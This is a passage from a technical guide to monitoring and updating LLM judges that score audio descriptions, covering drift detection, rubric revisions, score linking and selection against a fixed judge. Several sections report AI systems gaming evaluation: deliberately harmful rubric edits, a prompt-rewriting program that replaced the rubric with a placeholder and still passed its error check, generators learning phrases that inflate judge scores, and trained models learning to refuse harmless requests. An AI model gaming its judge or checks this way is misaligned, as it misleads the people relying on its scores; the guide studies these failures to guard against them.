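### What Li's experiments found

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts, all with human ratings. Each run was a simulated stream of 1,200 texts, with any change starting at text 300. To test a real model change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored most dimensions slightly higher. The largest average shift was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 0.29 points on a five-point scale.

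| Test | Responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Model change detected, 200 anchors, one scored per 5 texts | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Model change detected, 150 anchors, one per 8 texts | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| Model change detected, 50 anchors, one per 20 texts | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| False alarms with no change, Li's method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms with no change, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

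The rolling z-test runs an ordinary significance test on the most recent anchor scores after each new score. Li describes it as standard industry practice. On the streams where the judge changed, 16 of the test's 60 alarms for responses and 10 of its 60 for summaries came before the change. Li reports a detection rate of 97% for responses instead of 60 out of 60, apparently because the 97% leaves out two alarms that came too early.

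A better classical method, the Page–Hinkley test, kept false alarms to 8% and 3%. But it detected the model change in only 8% of runs on responses and 40% on summaries, and setting its threshold required 60 extra streams that contained no change.

With 200 anchors, detection took a median of about 500 texts for responses and 555 for summaries, or roughly 100 and 110 anchor scorings. With one anchor per 20 texts, there were only 45 scorings after the change. The number of scorings therefore probably matters more than the number of anchors, although Li varied both together.

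The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash was an easy test of the verdict because it mostly raised scores. The main monitor reacts only to drops, so there was little risk of wrongly attributing the change to the generator. Li created a harder test by telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to score more strictly. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the texts also became worse.

| Guard window | Responses: wrongly blamed on the system | Summaries: wrongly blamed on the system |
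|---|---|---|
| 50 texts | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 texts | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 texts | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The stricter prompt lowered the summaries' scores more, so the anchor monitor reacted sooner.

Too few anchor scorings can be worse than none, because they can produce a wrong verdict when a team without anchors would at least know that its alarm was ambiguous. When Li made the judge artificially harsher by 0.25 and used 50 anchors, scoring one per 20 texts, the verdict wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on responses and 58 of 60 on summaries. With 200 anchors and one scored per five texts, this happened in 0 runs on responses and 5 on summaries.

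A verdict of "none" is weak evidence that nothing has changed. When only the texts became worse, the main monitor missed the decline in 17 of 60 runs on responses and 2 of 60 on summaries. Li also ran every test on stored scores and chose the changes to test, so detection rates may differ for changes a provider makes without notice. The whole arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every text.

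### Judge changes that an average can hide

The expert ratings play a smaller part in the anchor alarm than one might expect. For any anchor, the change in the gap is:

(new judge score − expert score) − (old judge score − expert score) = new judge score − old judge score

The expert score cancels out, so the alarm shows only that the judge's scores have moved. The team then needs the expert ratings to see whether the scores moved closer to them or further away.

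The alarm can also miss large changes in opposite directions, because it depends on an average and they can cancel out. When Zhang and Yang compared Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 on 220 research proposals, Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average, too little to rule out chance. But it was 0.80 stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones.

The team should therefore also compare the old and new scores separately for poor, middling and good anchors. It should check whether the judge now gives most anchors the same score, as Mistral-Small 3.2 did with the proposals. It should also check whether the ranking differs more between the old and new versions than between two runs of the same version. In Zhang and Yang's study, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between repeat runs of the same version was 0.68 to 0.82 for most versions. Between the old and new versions,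 it was 0.61 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma.

The shift measured on anchors can also be larger or smaller than the shift on other items. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on Zhang and Yang's anchors, nearly three times the shift on the other proposals. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the rest. Half of these anchors were deliberately clean or flawed examples, which may explain part of the mismatch. The team shouldn't correct the scores of new descriptions by simply subtracting the shift it finds on its anchors.

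### An unchanged judge on new material

Anchor scores can't show that an unchanged judge is failing on new kinds of description, the problem Kleinkop and colleagues call judge drift. If the team's anchors are mostly cooking clips and vlogs come to make up half the stream, the judge can overrate the vlogs' timing every month while its anchor scores stay the same.

Ameur and colleagues cite a case in which three judges assessed AI agents carrying out tasks on websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long attempts can differ in other ways. Even so, error rates measured mainly on short attempts would be badly wrong for an agent that takes many steps.

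Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of each agent's output. In their simulation of four agents, correcting every agent's success rate with the same two judge error rates left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points. Random human checks kept each agent's average error below 0.3 points.

Meta found a serious failure only after it began checking live output. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a group of judges for customer-service chatbots that had been in use for over a year. Its separate measures all looked acceptable. But when the company compared its verdicts with audited human labels on live conversations, the judges were no better than chance at detecting failures caused by the chatbot's own limitations:

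share of real failures flagged − share of other conversations flagged = −0.022

A perfect judge would score 1 on this measure. After repeated audits and revisions, the judges reached 0.55. Luo and Gao can't say which revision helped, because the company changed the guidelines, the judges and the raters' training over the same period.

### When the human standard moves

Frozen expert ratings also can't show that the experts have become stricter. If the experts start giving lower scores to new descriptions of the same quality, the old ratings and the judge's scores on the anchors still stay the same.

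*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found a shift like this among visitors to Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The researchers studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that didn't change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. It rose at a similar rate among people who kept voting, so a change in who voted can't fully explain it.

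People's choice between the two answers was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change, which suggests that visitors had raised their standards for an acceptable answer without changing how they ranked the models. The data didn't include the text of the questions, so harder questions could explain part of the rise, but controlling for the questions' language, subject and difficulty barely changed the result.

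These were members of the public voting without a rubric, and trained describers with written score levels should drift less. The effect is still large enough that it is risky to assume they don't drift at all. Chen and colleagues removed most of it by subtracting the monthly change measured on other unchanged models, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A team can do something similar by having its experts rate old descriptions again.

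### Netflix's weekly check

Netflix watches for drift with fresh texts instead of anchors. Kong and colleagues score the judge on each weekly sample of about 300 rated explanations, using the same three measures that guided their rubric tuning. They calculate these measures for each human rater too, and the company raises an alert if:

judge's result < raters' average − 2 × standard deviation between raters

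Suppose three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad texts. Their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 5 points, so Netflix would raise an alert if the judge caught fewer than 80%. The company also applies the rule separately to newly added titles, where it expects problems to appear first.

Tying the limit to rater disagreement makes sense when a week's texts are unusually hard, because people will disagree more and the judge shouldn't have to do better than they do. But poorly trained raters also disagree more. If the three raters caught 95%, 80% and 65% of the bad texts, the limit would fall to 50%, and a judge that missed almost half of them wouldn't trigger an alert. The hypothetical team should add a fixed minimum for the limit.

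The raters also have a slight advantage over the judge, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority label. If three raters and a judge were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, a rater would agree with the majority on 91% of texts and the judge on 88%. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each rater with the combined rating of the others. They found that this works well only with four or more raters, because with three, only two are left to compare against.

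The rule raised no alert during five weeks of online testing, which could mean that the judge was stable or that the rule was too forgiving. Netflix has never had to retune its judge in response to a live alert. In their weekly reading, reviewers also found problems that the agreement figures didn't reveal. Some texts met every criterion but were still confusing, and others compared stand-up specials that shared a label but came from very different cultures. When such patterns recurred, the company's writing experts revised the guidelines.

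### A monitoring schedule

The team needs both anchors, which can show that the judge has changed, and fresh ratings, which can show that it no longer suits the material. It also needs its experts to rate some items again, to check whether their ratings are consistent.

| When | What the team does | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before each monthly cycle | The judge scores all 60 anchors again on four dimensions (240 calls) | A changed judge |
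| During each cycle | Experts rate 40 random new descriptions without seeing the judge's scores | An unchanged judge that is less accurate on new descriptions |
| During each cycle | Three experts rate ten old anchors again, mixed in with new descriptions | A changed expert standard |
| After any known change to the model, prompt or rubric | The judge scores the anchors again before the team uses its new scores | An unintended effect of the change |

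Li's method suits a continuous stream better than the team's monthly batches. With one anchor for every five descriptions, the team would score anchors only 40 times a month. Li needed about 100 scorings to detect the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the team would take two and a half months to reach that number.

The team can instead use an ordinary test if it fixes the number of checks in advance. A year of monthly checks on four dimensions makes 48 tests. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 10%, each test can have a chance of 0.10 / 48 = 0.2%, which corresponds to a limit of about 3.1 standard errors. If two scores from the same judge version for the same description typically differ by 0.5 points (the standard deviation of the difference), the limit for the average change over 60 anchors is:

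3.1 × 0.5 / √60 = 0.20 points

A shift of 0.3 points would usually cause an alarm in the first month, but the 0.12-point fall in the timing score wouldn't, even if a stricter judge caused all of it. Scoring every anchor three times, both now and for the original baseline, would lower the limit to just under 0.12, so a 0.12-point shift would still cause an alarm only about half the time. If the team starts checking every day, or whenever a score looks odd, this limit no longer holds and the team should use Li's method.

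The fresh ratings are less precise. One month's 40 ratings give the margin of ± 0.22 calculated earlier, and three months' ratings narrow it to ± 0.13. Only about eight of the 40 will be vlogs, too few to judge vlogs separately. When a kind of video is new or growing, the team can have experts rate 20 more descriptions of it, as Netflix does with newer titles. For vlogs, that would narrow the margin from about ± 0.49 to ± 0.26, enough to detect the timing error of 0.6. The team should leave these extra ratings out of the overall average because they aren't part of the random sample.

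A team judging a continuous stream of items could track the judge's agreement with people at every step. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) does this with human labels for about 20% of the items. In a test on 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, its confidence intervals contained the true agreement rate at every step in more than 95% of runs.

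Re-rating ten anchors a month takes three experts about two and a half hours in total, at five minutes per description. After six months they will have covered all 60. If the difference between an anchor's old and new consensus rating has a standard deviation of 0.6, the team will then know the average change in the experts' standard to within ±0.15. The new ratings should go into a separate record, because overwriting the frozen ones would destroy the comparison.

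The three checks together point to the most likely source of a lower average score:

| Judge's scores on anchors | Judge minus experts on new descriptions | Experts' new ratings of old anchors | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed or unchanged | Unchanged | The judge |
| Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged | New descriptions that the judge scores less accurately |
| Unchanged | Changed | Changed | The experts' standard |
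| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The generator, or a different mix of videos |

The team can separate the two possibilities in the last row by comparing average scores within each kind of video. If timing is as good as before on both cooking clips and vlogs, the overall average has fallen only because there are more vlogs. "Unchanged" means any change was too small for the check to detect. When several checks show a change, the team should investigate the judge first, because a changed judge can also alter the gap on new descriptions.

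## Updating the judge and keeping scores comparable

A team that finds a problem with its judge has to fix it without losing the ability to compare this month's scores with last year's. The two goals conflict, because any change to the judge can change what a score of 4 means. An update should follow this order:

1. Find the cause. If the experts have become stricter by accident, the team should retrain them and leave the judge alone.
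2. Make the smallest change that fixes the error.
3. Tune that change on old and new expert ratings together.
4. Test it on ratings that played no part in the tuning.
5. Have the old and new versions score the same descriptions.
6. Record what changed, when, and by how much the scores moved.
7. Keep the old version working for as long as possible.

If a provider has replaced the model, the smallest change is to return to the previous one, which the team can request. Otherwise, the smallest change is a score correction, followed by a rubric edit, and then a new model or more training.

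After three months of the monitoring schedule, the hypothetical team has expert ratings for 120 randomly chosen new descriptions and 60 extra descriptions of vlogs. It sets aside 60 of these 180 as a new test set and tunes the judge on the other 120 plus the 90 in its original tuning set. The team can still use the original final test set to check whether the update has made the judge worse on older material, but it can't rely on that set alone because it has already seen the results and the set contains few vlogs.

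### Why an update needs old and new ratings

Kleinkop and colleagues tested repeated updates with PromptOps, their system for monitoring a judge and rewriting its prompt. The judge, GPT-5.4 nano, scored streams of 500 turns from conversations with online-shopping chatbots. In some streams, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214. The system updated the prompt on a fixed schedule, after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417.

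In one version of the system, each update changed only the rubric. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, read recent items with their human scores and wrote 12 candidate rubrics. The system then compared these and the current rubric on a small test batch and kept the best. The table shows how much lower the judge's error was than that of the original prompt, which stayed fixed. The figures are medians of three runs on one type of stream.

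| Items | Stage | Improvement over the original prompt | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164–214 | Just before the shift | 58.0% | 0.37 |
| 215–265 | Just after the shift, same rubric | −12.1% | 0.66 |
| 266–417 | After the next update | 10.8% | 0.69 |
| 418–500 | After the last update | 24.9% | 0.52 |

The tuned rubric was far better than the original prompt before the shift and slightly worse after it. It was probably too specialised to the earlier items, although Kleinkop and colleagues say their experiments don't prove this.

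The choice of test batch may have slowed the recovery. The system wrote new rubrics from the items since the last update but tested them on the batch before that, so at item 265 every item available for testing came from before the shift. On another type of stream, the same method's error went from 55.2% below the original prompt's to 77.7% above it, and was 106.4% above it after the update at item 265. The error fell to 35.8% below the original prompt's after the update at item 417, when half of the items available for testing came from after the shift. The team should compare candidate rubrics on old and new material separately.

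Changing only the examples in the prompt gave steadier results. With Gemma 4 as the judge, on the same type of stream as in the table, this method improved on the original prompt by 39.7% before the shift and 39.5% just after it. With GPT-5.4 nano, a smaller version of the method never gained more than about 11% on this type of stream.

Kleinkop and colleagues also tried updating the judge whenever its recent average error passed a limit. With a limit of 0.4 over the last 20 items, the rubric method's error for the whole stream fell to 0.47, from 0.53 on the fixed schedule, but this took more updates. With a limit of 0.6 over the last 50 items, the error was 0.56.

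All these results come from a setting with ideal feedback, where the system immediately received the average of three human ratings for every item. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is sparse, late and sometimes disputed. The invented team gets 40 ratings a month, so it would need more than a year to collect 500. It can't react within 20 items, and if it updated the judge often, it would have too few new ratings to test each update.

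### Rubric edits that pass the test and fail elsewhere

Editing a rubric to improve a judge's agreement with human preferences on the test data can reduce that agreement on other material. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, call this rubric-induced preference drift. Their judges read two chatbot answers and picked the better one. The researchers edited the rubric, checked the judge's agreement with human preferences on a benchmark dataset, and then measured it on a separate target dataset.

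In the worst case, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%, while its accuracy on the target fell 27.9 percentage points, from 82.6% to 54.7%, which is barely better than chance. The rubric edits looked natural, and people tended to prefer the edited rubrics in blind comparisons.

Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for harmful edits, so this figure shows how much damage an edit can do rather than the typical effect. When they tuned the rubric only to do well on the benchmark, Qwen's accuracy on four target datasets changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. Ordinary editing is much safer, but benchmark accuracy rose even in the case with the 4.7-point loss.

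The edits change how much weight the judge gives to different criteria. In one example, the original rubric rewarded depth and detail, while the edited one penalised extra context unless the user had asked for it. Both rules are reasonable and favour the same answer on many questions, but they led to different choices when the question was how a startup founder might introduce their work at a party. People preferred an answer with several natural phrasings. The judge agreed under the original rubric but chose the more direct answer under the edited one.

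The team could easily make a similar mistake by adding "Prefer short descriptions" to the clarity rubric after testing the rule on cooking clips with one person in them. In a vlog with three women on screen, the rule would favour "She laughs" over "The woman in the green coat laughs", and a listener wouldn't know which woman was laughing.

Training a model on the judge's choices passes the problem on to that model. Ding and colleagues had Qwen label 20,000 pairs of answers per dataset under each rubric, then trained models to prefer the answers it chose. A third model compared the trained models' answers on the target datasets. Models trained with the edited rubrics won only 40.2% and 41.7% of comparisons against models trained with the original rubrics. On the benchmark datasets they won 43.1% and 33.7%, even though the judge's measured accuracy there hadn't fallen. In the paper's examples,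 one model learned to give one-word answers and another to refuse harmless requests.

Common safeguards helped only partly. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark cut the loss from 9.5 to 4.3 points in one case but left the full 27.9-point loss in another. A majority vote of three judges recovered at most 3.7 points, probably because all three used the same rubric. The team therefore needs expert ratings for every kind of video the judge will score, and it should reject an update that improves the overall result by making the judge worse on one kind.

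### Telling progress from chance

After several updates, small differences between versions can look like a trend. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports six rounds of changes to a judge that scores code from 1 to 5, with each round using the same 54 repositories.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
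| 2 | Tighter score definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | A maximum score for server code that leaks memory | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to check the code step by step | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | A maximum score for interface code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | The reason comes before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 differ from the first by at most two repositories, so they don't show that any of the changes helped or hurt. Round 6 changed none of the scoring rules and matched five more repositories than round 5. Wahi concludes that fixing the order of the output works better than rewording the rubric.

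Putting the reason first takes almost no extra work, and the team's judge already does it. But the evidence that rewording doesn't work is thin. Round 6 beat the starting rubric by only three repositories in a single run, and rewriting the rubric did improve Netflix's judge. The labels are also weak, as Wahi admits. Engineers scored only 15 of the repositories, and a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39.

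Wahi also found that a prompt tuned on a subset of 15 repositories matched 80% of the scores there but only 51.9% across all 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, the prompt matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The labels may explain some of the gap, but the match rate on the tuning subset was clearly far too high to represent the prompt's overall performance.

A program that accepts updates automatically can also accept one that breaks the judge. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, the model that rewrote the prompt replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the program filled in a 3 every time. That 3 was closer to the typical human score than the judge's earlier scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program accepted the new prompt. The team should count a reply without a score as a failure and have a person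 read every new rubric before the judge uses it.

### When people revise their criteria

Sometimes the rubric needs to change because the experts have learned something from the descriptions. Shankar and colleagues saw this happen with EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automatic checks. A language model suggests criteria and writes several checks for each one, either as code or as a prompt for a judge. The user edits the criteria and marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

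The nine practitioners in the study checked a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Their criteria drifted as some people added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by rejecting any output in which one of the extracted names wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing that it was bad.

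Checks can work better when people help choose the criteria. On 100 product descriptions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones. SPADE, which is fully automatic, used nine checks and caught 49%. Both systems wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions. The comparison favours EvalGen somewhat, because the same researchers chose its criteria and graded the descriptions.

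Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new questions. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) works from the same assumption and has users build scoring rules from the outputs. Its method looks for features that outputs with the same score share and other outputs lack. The team could do this for coverage by comparing descriptions its experts scored 2 with those they scored 3.

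### Revising the standard or lowering it

The change from "all" to "most" could have corrected a rule that was too strict, or it could mean that people had got used to the model's mistakes.

Wahi suggests a useful test for a new rule. The rule should still be correct if someone replaced every case in the test set, and the reason for it should come from the subject itself. In Wahi's example, a limit on contract length passes if it comes from a professional standard, but fails if someone chose it because three failing test cases exceeded it.

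Suppose vlogs often show text messages on screen, which the team didn't consider when it wrote its rubric for cooking clips. Blind viewers lose track of the story when the narration skips these messages, so the team adds a coverage rule requiring descriptions to include any on-screen text the story depends on. The team noticed the gap through the generator's output, but it added the rule because listeners need that text, so the rule would apply equally to a description written by a person.

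Suppose the generator keeps writing "someone opens the oven" when the video clearly shows a woman. The experts get tired of marking this down and propose to make identifying people optional. Listeners still need that information, so the new rule would only fit the rubric to the generator's weakness. The team can catch such proposals by asking a describer who hasn't seen the generator's recent work to apply the rule to human descriptions, and by asking blind viewers what they would miss.

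Every revision makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, so the team should collect proposed changes and make them together, perhaps twice a year, unless a rule is causing serious errors.

### Which ratings to redo

Old ratings stay valid if a revision only makes the wording clearer. To check this, the experts can rate 20 old descriptions again using the new wording. If their scores don't shift consistently in one direction, the team can keep the rest of the old ratings.

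If the revision changes which score a description deserves, the old ratings for that dimension are no longer valid. The team has to re-rate the anchor set and any other descriptions it will use to tune or test the new judge. Three experts would need 15 hours to re-rate all 60 anchors, or less if only coverage has changed.

The experts' written reasons can save some of this work. If the team decides that an invented family relationship, such as "her son", is now a major error, it can search the experts' comments for that mistake and send back only the descriptions where they noted it. This doesn't work for the rule about text messages, because the experts weren't looking for missing messages when they wrote the old comments.

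If the experts' standard has shifted unintentionally, the team should keep the rubric and correct the recent ratings. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) shows one way to do this. People rated research ideas in two waves, and some control ideas appeared in both. The researchers calculated how much each person's ratings of the control ideas had changed and subtracted that change from the person's other second-wave ratings. The team can use its re-rated anchors in the same way. If one describer now scores them 0.2 lower, the team adds 0.2 to that describer's recent ratings.

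The team also has to check that the judge follows the revised rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8% of the verdicts flipped in the test with Gemma and 32.2% in the one with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that probably doesn't explain most of the failures. If the judge follows the added rule about text messages, coverage scores should fall for descriptions that skip the messages and barely change elsewhere.

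### Linking two judge versions

Suppose the old judge gave last cycle's generator an average of 4.1, and the new judge gives this cycle's generator 4.0. The generator seems to have become slightly worse. But both judges also scored a shared set of descriptions, and the new judge's scores there were 0.3 lower on average. The team can convert the new average to the old scale:

4.0 + 0.3 = 4.3

The estimated gain is 4.3 − 4.1 = 0.2 points.

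This estimate has a wide margin. Suppose each cycle has 200 descriptions, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the link comes from 100 other descriptions on which the difference between the judges has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is:

√(0.8² / 200 + 0.8² / 200 + 0.5² / 100) = 0.094

The gain is therefore 0.2 ± 0.18, only just distinguishable from zero.

If the team has kept last cycle's descriptions, it can have both judges score everything from both cycles. With four dimensions, this takes 800 extra calls to each judge. If the shift really is constant, the results will look like this:

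| | Last cycle's generator | This cycle's generator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| New judge | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Each row compares the generators with a single judge, so the team no longer needs to convert scores. If the old judge showed a gain of 0.2 and the new one showed none, experts would have to decide whether the generator had improved. A gain in both rows could also come from easier videos. To rule that out, the team can run the new generator on last cycle's videos.

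The judges shouldn't see each other's scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that leaving an earlier score in the request makes the next judgment less independent.

Real version changes can easily shift scores by more than 0.2. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays from 0 to 1,000. Five changes of model version moved the average score by 19 to 133 points. The largest, a fall of 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, corresponds to about half a point on a five-point scale. Anyone unaware of the version change would have thought the students' writing had got much worse.

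Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removed this false decline on average. In 95% of simulated updates, the remaining error was within 13 points. A shared set of 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. The team should choose the size of its shared set based on the smallest change it wants to detect.

### When a constant shift is unsafe

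Adding 0.3 to every new score works only if the new judge scores the descriptions being compared about 0.3 lower than the old judge would. Suppose it scores weak descriptions 0.6 lower and good ones the same, and the shared set contains equal numbers of each. The average shift is then 0.3. If this cycle's generator writes only good descriptions, its average of 4.0 needs no correction, and adding 0.3 makes a loss of 0.1 look like a gain of 0.2.

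Zhang and Yang sort version changes into three kinds, each with its own remedy.

| What changed | How the team can tell | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the level of the scores | The ranking is as stable as between two runs of one version | Apply a shift or fit a new score mapping |
| The ranking | The versions agree less with each other than either does with itself | Score the old descriptions again with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
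| The ability to tell descriptions apart | More than half get the same score, or good and bad anchors score almost alike | Don't use the new judge |

The team should check these from the bottom row up. Zhang and Yang's version of the test takes about 200 calls. They chose its limits after seeing some of their data, so the limits are a starting point rather than an established standard.

A correct average can also hide large changes in individual scores. For the change from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6, a linear correction fitted on 40 randomly chosen research proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average shift. But even when fitted on all 220, it explained less than 8% of the variation in the shift between proposals. The two versions also disagreed on 37% of the proposals in the top 30%. For Gemma, whose shift changed direction between weak and strong proposals, corrections fitted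 on 80 proposals usually removed less than two thirds of the average shift.

This matters when the judge decides which descriptions to publish. One of Sunkavalli's judges was so strict that, with a pass mark of 600 points, it failed 56% of all essays when people had passed them. A constant correction cut that share to 10%, but raised the share of essays that the judge passed and people failed from 1% to 16%. The team should therefore use expert ratings to reset any pass mark for each judge version.

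Applying a constant shift is also unsafe if the shift needed differs between cooking clips and vlogs and their proportions have changed, or if many scores are already close to 5. Nor can a constant shift link scores across a revision that changed what a dimension measures. For example, if coverage now includes text messages, the team has to score the old descriptions under the new rubric or start a new series.

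Errors also accumulate across links. If the team changes its judge every month and each link has a standard error of 0.05, a chain of 12 links has a standard error of 0.05 × √12 = 0.17, or a margin of about ±0.34. The team can avoid the chain by having every judge version score the same stored descriptions, provided those descriptions still resemble current ones.

### Recording the break and keeping the old judge

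On the team's charts, the old line should end where the new judge takes over, and the new one should start at least a cycle earlier so that the two overlap. A single joined line would hide the change. The record for each update should give:

- the date, the reason and the exact change to the model, prompt, rubric, settings or mapping
- the shift on the shared descriptions and its margin, for each dimension and kind of video
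- the ratings used for tuning and for the test
- any ratings the experts redid, and under which rubric

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a documentation template for judge models, adds a definition of the quality the judge is meant to measure and an account of how the team validated any new criteria, both of which teams can easily forget.

Keeping the old version of the judge lets the team reverse a bad update and score later descriptions on the old scale. For an open model, this means storing the weights, prompt, settings and mapping. A team that uses a provider's model may lose access to the old version. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli during the study, after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Such a team should therefore have its current judge score a large shared set while the model is still available, and keep every score and written reason.

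## Improving the descriptions against a fixed judge

So far, the team has used its judge only to measure descriptions, but it can also use the judge to improve them. It can choose the prompt that scores highest, keep the highest-scoring of several drafts, send the judge's reasons back to the generator for a rewrite, or train the generator to earn higher scores. Each method in this list optimizes against the judge more strongly than the one before. All of them make the scores a less reliable measure of quality, even if the judge never changes.

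The judge overrates some descriptions and underrates others. In a random sample these errors partly cancel out, but a team that keeps the highest-scoring descriptions ends up with a larger share of overrated ones. Suppose one draft for the oven clip is correct but gets a 4 because the judge misreads the towel's colour, and another swaps the woman and the boy but gets a 5 because the judge misses the error. A team that chooses by score would publish the incorrect draft.

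### The best of 16 drafts

In the simplest case, a judge's score is the true quality of a text plus an error. Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The team picks the highest-scoring of 16 drafts.

1. The variances add, so the judge's scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2 = 1.41.
2. The highest of 16 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.
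3. The winning score is therefore 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 points above average.
4. Quality accounts for half of the variance in the scores, so on average it accounts for half of the winner's lead, or 1.25 points. The other 1.25 points are error.

The last step uses a rule that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state in general form:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

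The judge is still useful here, but reporting an improvement of 2.5 would be a mistake. A perfect judge would have picked a draft 1.77 points better than average, and this one achieves 71% of that gain, a fraction equal to its correlation with quality.

The split gets worse when the drafts are similar. If their quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the winner gains 1.97 points on the judge's scale and 0.39 in quality. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how much the judge overrates the winner:

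overrating = √(V × (1 − λ)) × m

V is the variance of the judge's error, λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, and m is the expected maximum of as many standard normal values as there are drafts. If all the drafts are equally good, λ is zero and the whole gain in score comes from the judge's error. When a generator's drafts are consistently good, most of the gain therefore comes from that error.

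### Shared errors and rare large ones

Some errors affect every draft description of a video equally, for example when the judge overrates descriptions of all vlogs, so they don't change which draft scores highest. If half of the error variance were of this kind, the gain in quality would rise from 1.25 to 1.44.

Errors that favour worse texts do more damage. For example, a judge might reward detail that clutters the narration. If its errors correlated with quality at −0.5, the winning description would gain 1.77 points on the judge's scale but only 0.88 in quality.

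Rare, very large errors are the most dangerous. Suppose a judge scores drafts perfectly, except that 1% of them, good or bad, contain a phrase that earns the top score, five standard deviations above average. The table compares this judge with the one in the simplest case.

| Drafts to choose from | Ordinary errors: gain on the judge | Ordinary errors: gain in quality | Rare large errors: gain in quality |
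|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 4.29 | 2.15 | 0.02 |

Choosing from more drafts always helps if the judge makes ordinary errors, but if it makes rare, large ones, quality rises and then falls, because a large enough set of drafts almost always contains the phrase that triggers such an error. The second judge would look excellent beforehand, with a correlation of 0.89 with quality. The team's final test of 90 descriptions would probably contain at most one example of the phrase.

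*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this contrast. If the error is independent of quality and large errors become rare faster than exponentially, stricter selection keeps raising expected quality as long as better texts exist. If the errors are heavier-tailed, the usual remedy, penalising a generator for moving too far from its original behaviour, doesn't prevent the failure.

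### Why the old score mapping stops working

In the simplest case, a linear mapping of the judge's scores solves the problem. The mapping fitted on ordinary drafts would be 0.5 × judge score, which correctly converts a gain of 2.5 into 1.25. A constant shift wouldn't help, because the judge's average error on ordinary drafts is zero.

Even the linear mapping fails once the generator changes. The team's clarity mapping converts a judge score of 5 into 4.3. Suppose the generator learns during training to use a stock phrase that earns muddled descriptions a 5 from the judge. Experts might give those descriptions an average of 3.5, but the mapping will still return 4.3.

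### Choosing a prompt

Choosing between a few prompts exploits the judge's errors the least, because each prompt's score is an average over many videos. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging over 200 videos reduces it to 1/√200 ≈ 0.07 points. Averaging doesn't reduce the judge's bias toward one prompt's style.

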